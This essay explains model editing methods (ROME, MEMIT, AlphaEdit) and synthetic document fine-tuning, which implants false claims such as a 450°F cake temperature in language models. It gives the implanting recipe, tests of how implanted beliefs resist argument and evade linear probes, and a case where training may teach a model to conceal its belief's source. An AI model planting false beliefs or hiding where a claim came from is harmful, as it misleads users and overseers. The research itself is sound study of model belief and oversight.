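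How much a model's argument should move someone depends on how the model came to argue for that side. Suppose Ruth thinks a theory is as likely to be true as false, and a model gives her an impressive case for it. An honest model might make such a case 80 per cent of the time when a theory is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, so her confidence should rise from 50 to 80 per cent. If the model has been instructed to argue for the theory regardless, and would always produce an impressive case, the case is no evidence that the theory is true, and her confidence should stay at 50 per cent. If she thinks the two kinds of model are equally likely, the chance of hearing such a case is 90 per cent if the theory is true and 60 per cent if it is false, so her confidence should rise only to 60 per cent.

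The same distinction separated the history teacher who looked up the battle of Waterloo from someone who hands out a pill regardless of what is in the history books. A one-sided argument can still inform Ruth if its facts are true and new to her, which is why juries listen to barristers. But she then has to judge the facts herself and ask what the other side would say about them.

Participants don't seem to make much allowance for the model's attempt to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, people warned that the model would try to change their minds moved by 9.1 points, nearly as much as those who weren't warned. Perhaps they judged each fact on its merits. That probably did them little harm, because the model hadn't been instructed to mislead them, but it would leave them exposed to a model that made things up.

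In the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues instructed the model to argue against every conspiracy theory that participants named. This is a fairly good rule, because most popular conspiracy theories are false. When the researchers had an automated fact-checker examine the participants' theories, it classed 91 per cent as false and 2 per cent as true. But the rule would also make the model argue against the rare theory that is true.

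About 1 per cent of people in the 2024 experiments named real conspiracies, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall, which is what we would expect if good evidence is hard to argue away. But Costello and colleagues had too few of these cases to rule out a very large change in either direction.

A model can help choose which side to argue. GPT-5.2 apparently judged most of the theories false and refused to promote them, and GPT-4o sometimes reasoned its way out of a conspiracy theory when told to keep to the truth. Both responses depended on what the models had already learned, so an honest model can still be wrong. If the railway moved Ruth's train after the model's training ended, the model could argue for 11.40 in good faith, quoting a timetable that was accurate when printed. Ruth would do better to read the poster, and someone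 would have to correct the model.

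## Overwriting one fact in a language model's weights

If a model still gives 11.40 for Ruth's train, its developers could retrain it on newer text, but that is an expensive way to fix one fact. Model editing instead changes a small share of the model's weights so that it gives a new answer about that fact. Engineers have the kind of access to a model that Dennett imagined for his surgeon, but they still have to find the right weights, and they face Tom's problem when someone asks the edited model a follow-up question.

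### Whether a language model has beliefs

An edit can correct a false belief only if the model has beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) think it is too quick to infer from a model's many correct answers that it knows things and therefore believes them. People can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed by, but the snow doesn't know anything.

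They grant that some of a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of these are beliefs. Being false is alone enough to make a belief defective, but an accountant who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. Training on text alone adjusts a model to predict the next word, and a false picture of the world that improved its predictions would serve that purpose. They conclude that a model trained only this way generally has no beliefs.

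Most models people use have had further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of the purpose of the model's internal states. These states can then be beliefs, and contradictions between them would be faults.

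Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a claim p. Someone asks the model "Is it the case that p?", adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, as(p), and does the same for all the ways of disagreeing, ds(p). The model's degree of confidence, or credence, is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If the model gives a 60 per cent probability to agreeing with a claim, 20 to disagreeing and 20 to changing the subject, its credence in the claim is 60/80, or 0.75. If its credence is 0.6 both that Ruth's train leaves at 11.10 and that it doesn't, the two credences are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. With true claims counted as 1 and false ones as 0, their squared errors total 0.52 whether or not the train leaves then. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would total 0.50, so the incoherent pair is further from the truth in both cases.

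A sceptic can reply that raters reward what they think is true, and they are sometimes wrong, a difficulty Hofweber and colleagues admit. Their account also makes beliefs depend on a model's history. Two models with identical weights would answer every question alike, yet one might have beliefs and the other not, because only one got its weights through training for truthfulness.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses two further doubts. A model trained on text by many writers may be more like a simulator of different speakers, which makes it unclear whose belief an edit changes. Or it may be more like a database, which nobody expects to resolve its own contradictions.

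We can judge an edit without settling these doubts. An edited model has the new belief to the extent that it uses the new fact when answering related questions and doing tasks that depend on it. Sceptics who prefer to call this stored information rather than belief can run the same tests.

### Finding where a model stores a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle." The model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward module then processes each list separately.

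The researchers ran the model three times on each sentence. In the first run, they recorded all its internal states. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but put back one recorded state, to see how far that restored the right answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. After further tests, Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading the subject's name.

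The researchers tested this by rewriting one of these modules to change a fact. The edits worked best in the middle layers, as predicted. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where tracing locates a fact and where edits succeed, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stored the old fact there.

### The ROME edit

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one grid of weights in a feed-forward module as a memory. The grid, W, takes in a list of numbers called a key, k, which represents the subject. It returns another list called a value, v, which carries information about that subject, so that Wk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the edit must make its key return a new value while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

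W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the grid before the edit, and W' is the grid after it.
- k\* is the key for the Space Needle, averaged over about 50 short random texts that end with its name.
- v\* is the new value. A search finds numbers that make "Paris" likely when they replace the module's output, while changing as little as possible how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
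- C summarises which directions keys usually point in, estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from heavily used directions.
- Λ is the gap between the new value and the one W returns now, divided by a number that makes the edit land exactly on v\*.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a grid of the same shape as W.

A small example has keys and values of only two numbers. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns whatever it receives, and let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). The divisor is then 1, so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding Λ(1, 0) to W gives a grid with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which turns any key (a, b) into (0, a + b):

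| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a related key | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The third key's value changes because the key points partly in the same direction as the edited one. The formula makes this change regardless of what the key represents. The change is welcome if the key comes from another description of the Space Needle, but if it belongs to the museum next door, the edit may have changed the model's stored location for the museum as well.

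Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 statements. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96 per cent of reworded prompts. On similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it favoured the right answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also installed the new answers, but the model then favoured the right answer on similar subjects only 40 per cent of the time.

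All the new answers in CounterFact are false. The formula does not depend on where the Space Needle stands, so someone has to find that out before choosing v\*.

In one test, researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Both claims are new falsehoods that fit the edit, much as a taxi driver called Alfonso fitted the patient's belief that he had a brother.

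The edit also works in only one direction. A model edited to locate the Space Needle in Paris may still output "Space Needle" when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark, and changing that answer takes a second edit. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and it changes only one fact at a time.

### Changing thousands of facts

Meng and others soon followed it with MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write the aim of such methods as finding the change Δ that minimises

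‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold those of the facts the editor wants to keep. The first term measures the error on the new facts, and the second measures the damage to the old ones. Any solution is a compromise between the two, and the damage builds up over many rounds of editing.

AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions orthogonal to the protected keys, K₀. It multiplies the change, Δ, by a matrix P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. The protected keys therefore produce exactly the same outputs as before, however large the change is.

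In the small example, suppose the editor wants to protect the related key (0.8, 0.6). The only direction that key doesn't use is the one at right angles to it, (0.6, −0.8). Without a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep the change small, the smallest permitted edit gives a grid with rows (0, 1.33) and (1, −0.33). The edited key still returns (0, 1), and the related key keeps its value of (0.8, 0.6). But the unrelated key (0, 1), which the first edit did not affect, now returns (1.33, −0.33). If the editor protected that key too, no direction would be free and no edit would be possible.

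Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room for edits. Fang and colleagues estimate the protected directions from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and count a direction as free if the sampled keys barely use it. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99 per cent of cases with AlphaEdit, against 66 per cent with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's score on similar subjects still fell from 89 to 68 per cent, so the protection doesn't seem to extend to everything outside the sample.

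Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, used the published code and got nearly the same success rates as Fang and colleagues, but could not reproduce the scores for the consistency of the edited models' text. AlphaEdit's performance held up through 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues had reported, but declined after about 5,000. Heavy editing also made models worse at general language tasks and changed how they refused unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer models, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute partly to differences in how those models are built.

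### Asking for directions

Suppose an editor changes a model's weights so that it says the Space Needle is in Paris, then asks it how to get to the Space Needle from downtown Seattle. If the model uses the new fact, its directions should include a flight. If it recommends the monorail, the edit has changed little more than a sentence. The surgeon likewise changed little more than a sentence in Tom, who insisted that he was an only child with a brother.

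Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a systematic test of this kind. Ripple effects are the changes in other answers that should follow when one fact changes. For the Space Needle, their criteria would include whether the model:

- draws logical consequences, such as that the tower is now in France
- combines the edit with other facts, for example to name the mayor of the city where the tower stands
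- applies the edit when a question uses another name for the tower
- leaves alone facts that don't depend on the location, such as its height

The test included only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only follow-up questions whose component facts the model had got right before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND averaged between 38 and 66 per cent correct on the follow-up questions, depending on the model and the set of facts. The methods did well on questions that used alternative names and much worse on most other kinds.

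In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to a LLaMA model, the model gave the old answer in only about a fifth. It gave no definite answer in 45 per cent, and in the rest its answer was wrong in some new way or had nothing to do with the question.

Logical consequences were harder to get right for popular subjects. In one model, ROME scored 54 per cent on this criterion for randomly chosen subjects and under 6 per cent for popular ones. A popular subject has more facts connected to it, so more has to change, as we would expect from holism about belief.

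The two-number example suggests why this is hard. An edit spreads to keys that point in a similar direction, but a logical consequence may involve a key that points in an unrelated one. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces unwanted side effects to correlations of this sort between a model's internal representations. To reach the logical consequences, methods such as *ChainEdit* (2025) use logical rules to work out which other facts should change, then update those too.

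Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. On the LLaMA model, this scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than ROME. The model could then use its ordinary processing to combine the new fact with what it had already learned, but the correction would not carry over to the next conversation.

### What should follow from an edit

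Testing an edit's ripple effects requires knowing how the model's other beliefs should change, and Hase and colleagues argue that often nobody can determine this. Model editing is a form of belief revision, so it faces problems that philosophers have not solved in decades of work on the AGM theory and its rivals.

Some edits leave several possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and it isn't clear how probable each should become. Other edits have consequences that nobody can list in full. If the Moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and called it rock.

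An edit also comes without context. "The Space Needle is in London" gives no source or evidence. It doesn't specify whether someone moved the tower or it was always in London, and the two possibilities require different changes, as they did with Ruth's train.

Hase and colleagues also doubt that the usual training steps could draw on an ability to revise beliefs, because predicting text from a fixed collection never required the model to revise anything. They note, as some evidence to the contrary, that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, which looks like a small part of such an ability.

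The researchers built an artificial world so that they could work out the correct answers after each edit. They generated 204 million words and word pieces of text in a simple formal language, using people and places from a public database. Some facts in this world made others likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers trained a small language model on the text, and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the same text and each edit.

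One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The ideal reasoner then changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model gave the new university but didn't change her occupation. Across all the cases where an edit should have changed a related answer like this, the model got that answer right 1 per cent of the time. It also didn't assign a higher probability to the statement that the edited sentence was true.

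This failure is striking, but the model has only 83 million weights and had not learned how words like "not" and "or" work even before the edits. Hase and colleagues also changed it with a limited form of fine-tuning rather than with ROME. Their ideal reasoner predicts an occupation from the university alone, which makes sense in a world generated by that rule. In the real world, someone who had read several times that Coates was a producer would have good reason to keep believing it after a correction about her degree.

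### How test formats inflated success

Later work cast doubt on whether editing reliably changes even the one fact it targets. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct models' wrong answers. In a Llama 2 model, the edits fixed 38.5 per cent of the answers on average, while the usual tests gave success rates of about 96 per cent.

Much of the difference came from teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words of an answer and checks whether the model predicts the next one. If the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the tester supplies "Wilhelm Conrad", whatever the model would have written, and checks whether it predicts "Röntgen". When a model writes its own answer, it bases each word on the ones it has already written, so a wrong first name can make the rest wrong too.

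The usual tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one. Without this cutoff, an edited model might write the physicist's name repeatedly, or answer a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st" and then add that the holiday ends at noon on April 2nd. In Yang and colleagues' figures for Llama 3, the success rate falls as conditions become more realistic. WISE, in the last column, adds a separate memory instead of overwriting the original weights.

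| Test conditions, each added to those above | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| The model builds on its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The largest drop comes from letting the model end its own answers. Some of those failures may come from trouble stopping rather than from the old belief surviving, since a model that repeats Röntgen's name has at least produced the right name. These failures would still be a serious problem for anyone using the model.

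The older measure for CounterFact is lenient in a different way. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) explains that this measure counts an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one. A model that gave the new answer a probability of 2 per cent and the old one 1 per cent would pass, though it would probably write something else. AlphaEdit's 99 per cent uses this measure, so it isn't comparable with the lower figures in the table.

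Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 corrections one after another, as developers would have to when errors keep turning up. Afterwards, ROME and MEMIT had success rates of 0.2 per cent or less under realistic conditions. Later corrections had disrupted earlier ones, and the models had lost most of their ability to answer unrelated questions. A form of fine-tuning did best, at about 40 per cent. MEMIT improved when it made all 1,000 corrections in a single batch, but no method reached 30 per cent when working in batches.

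Some comparisons are more favorable. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) finds that MEMIT remains competitive with other methods with many edits and does less damage to general performance. Yang and colleagues still think that editing weights is worth pursuing. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and larger models may do better. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME handled ripple effects better in larger models, though they doubted that size alone would solve the problem.

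Some researchers who develop editing methods have accepted the criticism of their tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a new method for continual editing and treats answers that the model writes by itself as a core measure of success. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) raises similar questions about the tests for side effects.

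Better scoring of answers may not be enough. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), which uses the term "surface compliance", argues that the usual tests check only the text a model produces, not whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside it. An edited model could answer 11.10 whenever asked about the last train and still plan Ruth's evening around 11.40.

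## Training a language model on documents that assert a falsehood

When researchers overwrite one fact in a language model, the model often fails to connect the new fact to everything else it has learned. Dennett's surgeon could have avoided this problem by writing in many beliefs that fit together, perhaps using a program to work them out. Language models can now serve as that program. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a language model writes thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, and researchers then fine-tune a model on them.

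Rowan Wang and others described the method in April 2025. Later that year, Slocum, Minder and colleagues used it to implant 24 false claims in language models and tested how far the models then treated them as knowledge (*Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*).

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

One of the claims is that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F (about 230°C), when it is really 350°F (about 175°C). The procedure for implanting it has four steps:

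1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and some of the consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim in such a world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It thinks of particular documents of each kind, writes them, then criticises and revises them.
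3. The researchers put a short marker at the top of each document and mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts.
4. They fine-tune a model to predict the next word of the texts in this mixture, much as its developers first trained it.

The documents average about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model is trained on roughly 20 million tokens about cakes and ovens. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim with one language model and $16 with a cheaper one.

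Hase and colleagues raised the problem that an edit usually comes without context. The description in the first step provides that context. Another false claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The Earth's year might then have a different length, or something might keep it the same, and the description can specify which. A third description, about traders who unconsciously favour certain prices, names Dr Elena Marconi as the discoverer and includes a study of 14 million trades, brain scans and a hedge fund that profited from the idea. Tom's surgeon would have needed about this much detail to convince Tom that he had a brother.

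Models fine-tuned without the marker and the web texts kept bringing up the implanted claim. A model that had learned a false history of the drug Relyvrio might mention it to someone asking about careers in healthcare policy. With the marker, the model is trained to predict only the text that follows it, not the marker. It therefore learns to raise the subject mainly after the marker, while still learning what the documents say.

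The variety of the documents mattered a great deal. Slocum and colleagues kept the number at 40,000 but generated them from fewer and fewer different instructions, until the documents were only paraphrases of the original description. The paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents when someone asked the model directly about the claim, but much less well when a question depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model trained on recipes, safety manuals and repair guides that all include the oven temperature apparently has more chances to connect it to other things.

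### Measuring the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth, which has three parts. The first is generality, or how far the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning. The second is robustness, or how well the claim holds up when the model scrutinises it or someone argues against it. The third is whether the model's internal states represent the claim the way they represent ordinary knowledge.

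They expected less plausible claims to be harder to implant, so they sorted the claims into four grades:

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Recent events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
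| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

To test how broadly the model applied the cake claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. They also asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries and for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that treats 450°F as normal should give a higher estimate. Like the request for directions to the Space Needle, these tasks require the model to use the claim.

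The robustness tests checked whether the model would keep asserting the claim when challenged. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it what was wrong with a passage that recommended 450°F. In a third, a second language model argued with it over four turns, pointing out contradictions that followed from the claim.

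Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out unclear answers. This keeps the scores simple, but a model's score would barely drop if it had become confused about oven temperatures.

### SDF against prompting and AlphaEdit

In the main comparison, the researchers implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, using each of three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 prompts that made the false claim as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, which overwrites weights while protecting a sample of other facts, they split each description into single sentences and edited those into the model.

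Prompting and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) led the model to use most of the claims in related tasks. AlphaEdit mostly did not, and it often installed only one aspect or consequence of a claim.

Prompting did much worse than SDF under pressure. Models given the claim only in a prompt often dropped it when told to scrutinise it or when another model argued against it. SDF models usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model by citing details from the invented world. Telling SDF models that they had learned something false lowered their belief only slightly.

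An SDF model might only be pretending to believe a false claim. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that such a claim was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions, but much less often when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. SDF models showed no such drop, which is good evidence that they weren't pretending, or at least not in the way an ordinary model does.

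The comparison is slightly unfair to AlphaEdit, because that method links one subject to one object and these claims are stories. The researchers had to fit sentences into that format, such as one giving the margin by which an abortion amendment passed in Kansas in 2022, and with too little context the model couldn't tell which vote it was about. Adding more versions of each sentence didn't help. Still, the real mistakes people want to correct will often be stories too.

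It is also odd to count it as a failure when a prompted model drops the claim. The only support for 450°F was in the prompt, and someone then gave the model reason to distrust it. A sensible person would drop the claim too. The robustness tests measure how closely an implanted claim behaves like established knowledge, which also survives much argument. But all 24 claims are false, so the objections were often good, and a belief counts as deepest by this measure when good objections weaken it least. Plato wanted an opinion to be held in place by an account of why it is true, but the SDF model's account is made up.

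SDF was weakest on the egregious claims. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked what was wrong with a passage that stated the law, the model could identify the law as the error. Its beliefs about gravity seem to be fragmented, as Ruth's might be about the last train.

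The probability that the original model gave to a false claim was a fairly good predictor of whether the claim would take hold. Slocum and colleagues measured this probability with a multiple-choice test before any fine-tuning, and it accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of their tests. A false claim about gravity conflicts with much more of a model's training data than a false claim about one golfer does.

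### Documents labelled as false

The documents are full of apparent evidence, so an SDF model might seem to have been persuaded, as Ruth was by the railway's poster. If so, the model should be more likely to believe documents that look trustworthy.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, invented, or missing, and this made no clear difference to what the models believed. They also put a warning at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. Some warnings also listed which parts were untrue. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others.

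When the researchers showed the models such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models easily noticed the warning and answered that the document was false. Fine-tuning made little use of that ability. Even after a warning, the words that the model has to predict still describe a cake baking at 450°F.

SDF is more like the pill than the poster in that its effect doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The same documents would have had the same effect if cakes really did bake at 450°F. A railway could use SDF to teach a model that Ruth's train leaves at 11.10, but if someone mistyped the time as 11.01 in the description, the model would learn 11.01 just as thoroughly.

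*Negation neglect* examines a related failure, in which models don't learn the negations in their training texts. One commenter on the paper compares this with the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable after repeated exposure. Another points out that even a person might draw the wrong lesson. If someone spent hours teaching you that Julius Caesar did not invent the spork, you would suspect that somebody thinks he did.

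The comparison with people is limited because searching for digits distracted Gilbert's readers, while nothing distracted the language models. Also, when the training texts were conversations that each began by telling the model to pretend a false description was true, the model no longer gave the false answers once that instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues suspect that this training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

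They also trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF before implanting the claims, and gave other models the post in the prompt. Neither weakened the beliefs. Unlike the woman who discovered that somebody had slipped her the Waterloo pill, these models had learned only that a method for implanting beliefs exists. That is a poor reason to doubt any particular belief, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The instruction saying that someone had just fine-tuned the model on something false gave it a better reason for doubt, but it also had little effect.

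### Thinking for longer

A model that learned the cake claim by predicting text might still reject it by thinking. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model whose developers had trained it to write out its reasoning before answering. They implanted six claims, two egregious, two subtle and two about recent events, and made the model think longer in four ways:

- They told it to think in 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps.
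- They asked for increasingly deep and rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They asked it to think as if for a set time, from five seconds up to a full working day.
- They forced an exact length, by cutting off reasoning that ran over and preventing the model from stopping early.

All four versions told the model to think critically, consider how reliable its knowledge was, and look for contradictions with other facts, but none consistently reduced belief in the false claims. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, because the model only repeated itself beyond that. More thinking also made little difference when they gave the model the full true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely.

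In one run on the cake claim, the model identified 350°F as common advice, compared it with 450°F and chose 450°F. Usually it made no such comparison. After taking a position early in its reasoning, it changed sides in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. When it changed, it tended to move towards the truth on egregiously false claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations: implanted beliefs may really withstand reasoning, or developers may not have trained models to use reasoning to question what they already believe, since math and programming puzzles seldom require it. They think future models may learn to do this, but it might also remain a niche skill that training does little to encourage.

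The second explanation fits the details better. The model rarely switched from the falsehood to the truth or the reverse, so runs that started with the truth mostly stayed with it too. The reasoning seems to elaborate on a first answer and seldom test it. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about whether the belief would survive reasoning that did test it.

Reasoning alone could not have corrected some of the false claims. Nobody can work out from first principles whether Dustin Johnson turned down a golf tour. If a model's memory of the event is wrong, it needs an outside source, such as a newspaper, just as Ruth needed the timetable. But a model that knows some mechanics could discover that something is wrong with an inverse cube law of gravity, because the planets could not keep to stable orbits under it. The few changes of mind towards the truth were on egregious claims like this one.

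The debates are harder to explain in this way. The second model found and laid out the contradictions, and Llama still kept most of its false beliefs. So Llama lacked the habit of looking for objections and also gave them too little weight once it had them. Its developers might never have trained it to weigh objections either, or the 20 million tokens of documents might have left too little contrary knowledge for an argument to build on.

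A lack of general ability doesn't seem to explain why models adopt false beliefs from the documents. Among models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, the implanted beliefs were at least as strong in the larger models as in the smaller ones, and they were very strong in GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested. Larger models probably learn more from the same documents.

A better test would first train a model to find and correct false claims among its own beliefs, then implant new claims, some true and some false, and see whether longer thinking removed only the false ones. If all the new claims were false, the model could pass by distrusting whatever it had learned last. So far, the result shows only that Qwen3-32B mostly failed to remove the false beliefs when reasoning briefly and from memory. It doesn't show that a model trained to question itself would also fail.

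### Looking for the belief inside the model

What a model writes may differ from how it represents a claim internally, so Slocum and colleagues also used linear probes. As a model reads a statement, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

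Here w is the list of the probe's weights, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with w = (1, −2) and b = 0. A statement with the list (3, 1) would total 1, giving a probability of about 0.73, so the probe would class it as true. The list (1, 2) would total −3, giving a probability of about 0.05. Researchers train the probe on statements already known to be true or false, adjusting w and b until it classes most of them correctly.

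A probe might succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with truth. But *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes earlier work in which researchers shifted a model's internal numbers along the direction a probe had found, and this changed which statements the model judged true. The model therefore seems to use at least some of what such probes detect.

The first probes were trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. In the Llama models, they classed most of the implanted claims, though not the most egregious ones, as true and the real facts as false. This happened whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by SDF. Prompted models readily stopped asserting the claims under pressure, so a claim can evidently pass this test without being a deep belief.

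In a second, stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics with no implanted claims. They trained each adversarial probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate the false claims from everything else, then tested it on the remaining topic. The probes detected most of the false claims and missed only the most plausible SDF claims: all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and those in three of the five topics about earlier recent events.

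A model may still believe an implanted claim that a probe can detect. The researchers found that one of these probes responded partly to whether a statement seemed hypothetical and partly to whether it seemed normal. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web texts do, and the models seem to have learned this along with the claims. SDF models often named the implanted belief when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. People can also hold an opinion they know is unusual.

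The probes failed to detect false claims when the model had read little or nothing that contradicted them. If the model's internal states represent a false report about Indonesia in the same way as a true one, no probe can tell them apart. A brain scan of the two women whose last trains left at different times had the same limitation.

### A model that accepts claims from its prompt

SDF needs a new round of fine-tuning for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. Safety researchers could use such a model to see how it behaves when it believes, for example, that nobody is testing it.

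The researchers had a language model invent about 10,000 false claims on subjects from biology to video games, and write documents that assumed each one was true. In the training data, they put each claim between the markers, followed by a document about it. They also included true claims, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the markers as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary questions with no claim or an irrelevant one.

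The model was meant to treat the claim as something it knew, so an answer counted as belief only if it relied on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. The original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions about new claims. The rate was 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000, rising by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of claims.

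The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made them easier. For claims from two public collections, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000. These figures should be read with caution because of the results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It relied on the claim in about 90 per cent of its answers, but in no more than 20 per cent without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the prompt.

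The smaller models sometimes made up details to defend a claim. One was given a prompt saying that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When told in a question that Apple's own history places the founding in Cupertino in 1976, the model blamed the confusion on a made-up branding campaign from 2006. Dennett's patient defended his belief in an imaginary brother in much the same way.

Even so, the beliefs generally held up less well than those of models given ordinary SDF on a single claim, both when a user pushed back and when a question took the true fact for granted. In one set of conversations, where a user twice told the model that it was wrong, the trained model held on to a false claim from its prompt 47 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did.

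Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never naming the prompt as its source. The belief rate rose further and matched ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger warn that a measure becomes harder to trust once a model is trained against it, and the scores after this stage don't show whether the model believed the claim any more than before.

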